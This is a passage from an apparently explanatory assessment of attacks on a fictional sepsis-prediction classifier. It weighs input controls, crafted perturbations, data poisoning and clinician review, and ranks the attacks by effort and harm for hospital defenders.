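| Authenticated data sources | Messages from an unknown machine; changes on the link | A false value from an authorised person or analyser |
| Range and unit checks | Misplaced decimals; most conversion errors | Any believable value |
| Cross-checks between linked values | A change to one value only | Changes made before the linked value is calculated |
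| Refusal outside the training range | Extreme inputs; the SVM's silent failures | Values like those of ordinary patients |
| Query limits | Searches for a perturbation; fast model extraction | A single falsified record; slow collection from real patients |
| Audit logs | Nothing at the time; they help investigators later | An attacker with someone else's password |
| Review of results near a cut-off | Changes that only just alter the result | Larger changes |

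Some of these controls work only if they are set carefully. The ImmunoScore's robustness study lists an acceptable range for each input, and the upper limit for both creatinine and lactate is 1,000. A device that enforced only limits this wide would accept the falsely converted creatinine of 106 mg/dL. An upper limit of 30 mg/dL would reject it, and would reject almost no genuine results. The device also needs a lower limit, perhaps 0.1 mg/dL, to catch creatinine values that are 88 times too low, such as the false 0.04 in the earlier example. It should also read the unit field in each message and refuse any value whose unit is missing.

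Refusal matters most for the radial-kernel SVM. When a patient resembles none of the support vectors, the device should show "No Result" instead of "no alert". The software can add up the similarities it has already calculated and refuse if the total is close to zero. Logistic regression doesn't calculate these similarities, so the manufacturer could store the average and spread of the training inputs and have the software refuse records that are far from the average relative to the spread. This avoids shipping patient records with the device. Very sick patients will sometimes trigger the refusal, and an attacker could trigger it on purpose, so staff need instructions to assess the patient without the device when this happens.

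A cross-check is useful only to the extent that the second value is independent of the first. For example, comparing a typed respiratory rate with the bedside monitor's reading is useful because the nurse enters only the typed value. Comparing a creatinine result with the previous day's catches sudden jumps, but it also flags some genuine results from patients whose kidneys are failing.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggest that hospitals store a hash of each result when it is captured, so that investigators can compare it with the data that the algorithm received. This control covers the whole path from the analyser to the model, and would expose the altered laboratory messages described earlier unless the attacker could also replace the stored hash. A legitimate unit conversion also changes the hash, so the comparison has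 to use the original value and unit. Medical IT is difficult to update, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, so many hospitals would need years to introduce this control.

In the earlier example, a nurse hid the patient's alert by entering a respiratory rate of 16 instead of 25. That value passes almost all these controls. The login is genuine, 16 is within range and in the right unit, many training patients had the same rate, and one entry does not reach a query limit. The log records the nurse's name, but next to a number that looks normal. A monitor that also measured the patient's breathing could reveal the false entry. Without one, the only remaining control is a review of borderline results. The false rate gives a probability of 0.44, so a hospital that reviews every result between 0.4 and 0.6 would check this patient.

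If the nurse writes 14, the probability is 0.37 and nobody reviews the patient. Most of the controls check where a value came from or whether a patient could have it, so a plausible lie from an authorised person passes both kinds of check. In the invented test set, reviewing every patient with a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 would involve about 125 of the 1,000 patients. It would reduce the number of alerts that an attacker could hide without triggering a review from 77 to about 55. A wider band protects more patients but takes more of the clinicians' time.

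Monitoring over time detects widespread changes. Under its plan for the ImmunoScore, Prenosis compares incoming data with data from a reference period. If the data have drifted, it notifies users, switches the device to "non-clinical use" and investigates. It also plans to check the device's accuracy once a year or whenever 750 orders are available.

Such a comparison would reveal a broken unit conversion, although a daily check of the median creatinine would find it much sooner. It would not reveal a few falsified records. If someone lowered the respiratory rate by nine breaths per minute for 1% of patients, the average would fall by 0.09, while the average for 750 patients varies by about 0.18 by chance.

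### Would anyone craft an input?

Range checks and signatures take little effort to add. Robust training can reduce accuracy, so whether to use it depends on whether anyone is likely to calculate a perturbation to attack a clinical model.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine is a plausible place for such attacks to emerge, because algorithms are increasingly used to decide who gets paid. They point to existing behaviour, such as some US providers billing for more expensive services than they performed and some doctors being inclined to exaggerate anaesthesia times. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised on its website against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, since insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor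 who adds selected codes to a record so that an algorithm approves a painkiller for a patient who badly needs it.

The opposing evidence comes mainly from other industries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite many real-world cases in which attackers defeated machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and say this is why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection, where outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or freely query it. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade detection. On this view, the practical attacks are blind changes that need no knowledge of the model.

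The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. All the existing practices that Finlayson and colleagues describe are simple, and they wrote in 2019 that cutting-edge attacks had yet to be found in health care. That statement is now seven years old and doesn't cover what has happened since. The German transplant case was also simple, since falsely reporting dialysis required only knowing how the score works. The billing advice falls between these simple practices and cutting-edge attacks. It is a small, precise change to an input that alters an algorithm's output, but billing offices could find it by noticing which claims were refused.

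In medicine, the lack of recorded crafted attacks is weaker evidence that they are rare than it is in network security, because an auditor cannot detect a false lactate value that stays within ordinary error. Attackers also do not need gradients to target a small clinical model. A stronger reason to doubt that they would use crafted perturbations is that these are rarely worth the trouble. Anyone who can change a patient's lactate by 0.5 can usually change it by 2, and a larger false value that is still plausible works without a copy of the model.

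Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), turn the question into arithmetic. They multiply the probability of an attack by its cost, and assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and fails against the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

accuracy lost < A × p,

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of predictions that are attacks. In their example, a model with 95% accuracy faces attacks on 1% of its predictions, so the robust version must reach at least 94.05%.

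The fictional device is right for 85% of the invented test patients. If one prediction in 10,000 is an attack, robust training is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.0085 percentage points. Even if an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit is about 0.09 points, or roughly one extra error per 1,000 patients. Raff and colleagues also count the computation needed for training, but their figures of 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount come from large models. A logistic regression with four inputs trains in seconds with or without robust training. For a small model, it is sensible to train a robust version as well, compare the accuracy of both on unaltered patient data, and use the robust one if it shows no detectable loss.

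For this device, controls against plain falsification and tampering should come before defences against crafted perturbations. This conclusion would change if the classifier's output automatically triggered a payment, because one organisation would submit thousands of records, see every output and profit from each success. Those profits would cover the cost of searching for a perturbation.

### Ranking the attacks on the fictional device

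The ranking below assumes that the logistic regression version runs on a hospital's own server, and that its model file is signed but administrators can edit the cut-offs, conversions and imputation values. The ranking is based on the access and effort each attack requires and the harm it could cause, because nobody has reliable data on how often these attacks occur.

| Rank | Attack | Who has access | Effort | Harm |
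|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False or withheld patient values | Hundreds of staff; patients to some extent | Seconds | One patient at a time; possibly fatal |
| 2 | Tampering with cut-offs, conversions or imputation values | A few administrators; intruders | One edit | Every patient, perhaps for months |
| 3 | Loss of service | Outside criminals; network staff | A break-in | Every patient, but staff soon notice |
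| 4 | Altered messages on the interface | Intruders on the network | A break-in and medical knowledge | Many patients |
| 5 | Poisoned data for the next version | Staff whose entries become labels; data suppliers | Months | Every later patient |
| 6 | Crafted perturbation | Someone with write access and a copy of the model or many queries | Some calculation | Little beyond rank 1 |

False values rank first because many people can enter them, the motives are ordinary and the input controls stop few of them. Tampering with settings such as the cut-off ranks second because few people have access and the hospital can cheaply extend the signature and the reference cases to cover these settings as well as the model. A reader could reasonably rank tampering first, since a single edit to the cut-off can affect more patients in a day than a careless nurse does in a year. Until the hospital has extended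 those checks, it should spend money on preventing tampering first, even though falsification is more likely.

Loss of service ranks above altered messages because it has already happened in hospitals. FDA's cybersecurity guidance cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients elsewhere. The laboratory results, by contrast, were altered in a demonstration on a test network.

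If the manufacturer retrained on dismissed alerts, poisoning would move up to second or third. For the SVM version, the assessor should also rank privacy risks in a separate list, with theft of the model file first because the file contains patients' measurements.

### When a clinician catches the error

The classifier can cause these harms only through a clinician's decisions, and the clinician may notice that something is wrong. Under FDA's order, devices of this type must not be the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. Review works best against a false alert, because the alert prompts someone to check the patient, and the attacker has not altered what they find at the bedside. It also helps if the screen lists each input with its value and collection time, so that a nurse who sees "respiratory rate 16" for a patient gasping for breath can tell that the value is false.

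Review is much weaker when an attack hides an alert, because nobody has a reason to look. Borderline patients are the hardest to review. Finlayson and colleagues note that medical diagnoses are often ambiguous, so an attacker could alter borderline cases and reviewers would have no easy way to check them. Review can also fail because the reviewer is sometimes the person who entered the false value.

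Clinicians may also trust the device too much. FDA lists overreliance among the risks of sepsis software and relies partly on a user study to control this risk. For the ImmunoScore, 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians looked at a picture of the result screen by video link, at least a day after their training. They had to find the collection times, read the values, interpret the score and say what they would do if there were no result. Everyone scored above the pass mark of 90%. None of the listed tasks asked them to notice a wrong input, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch a falsified value.

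A manufacturer could test whether doctors catch the classifier's errors by giving them invented cases, some containing a false input, and counting separately how many false alerts and how many missing alerts they catch. Until someone has done this for the device being assessed, an assessor should not lower the harm rating of a missing alert on the grounds that a doctor will review the patient.

Hospitals can also review a random sample of patients who had no alert. The invented test set has 750 such patients. A sample of 20 has less than a 3% chance of including one particular falsified record, but if a nurse has falsified 30 of the 750 records, the chance of including at least one is about 56%. The reviewer has to examine the patient or find a measurement from another source, because the false value looks normal on the chart.
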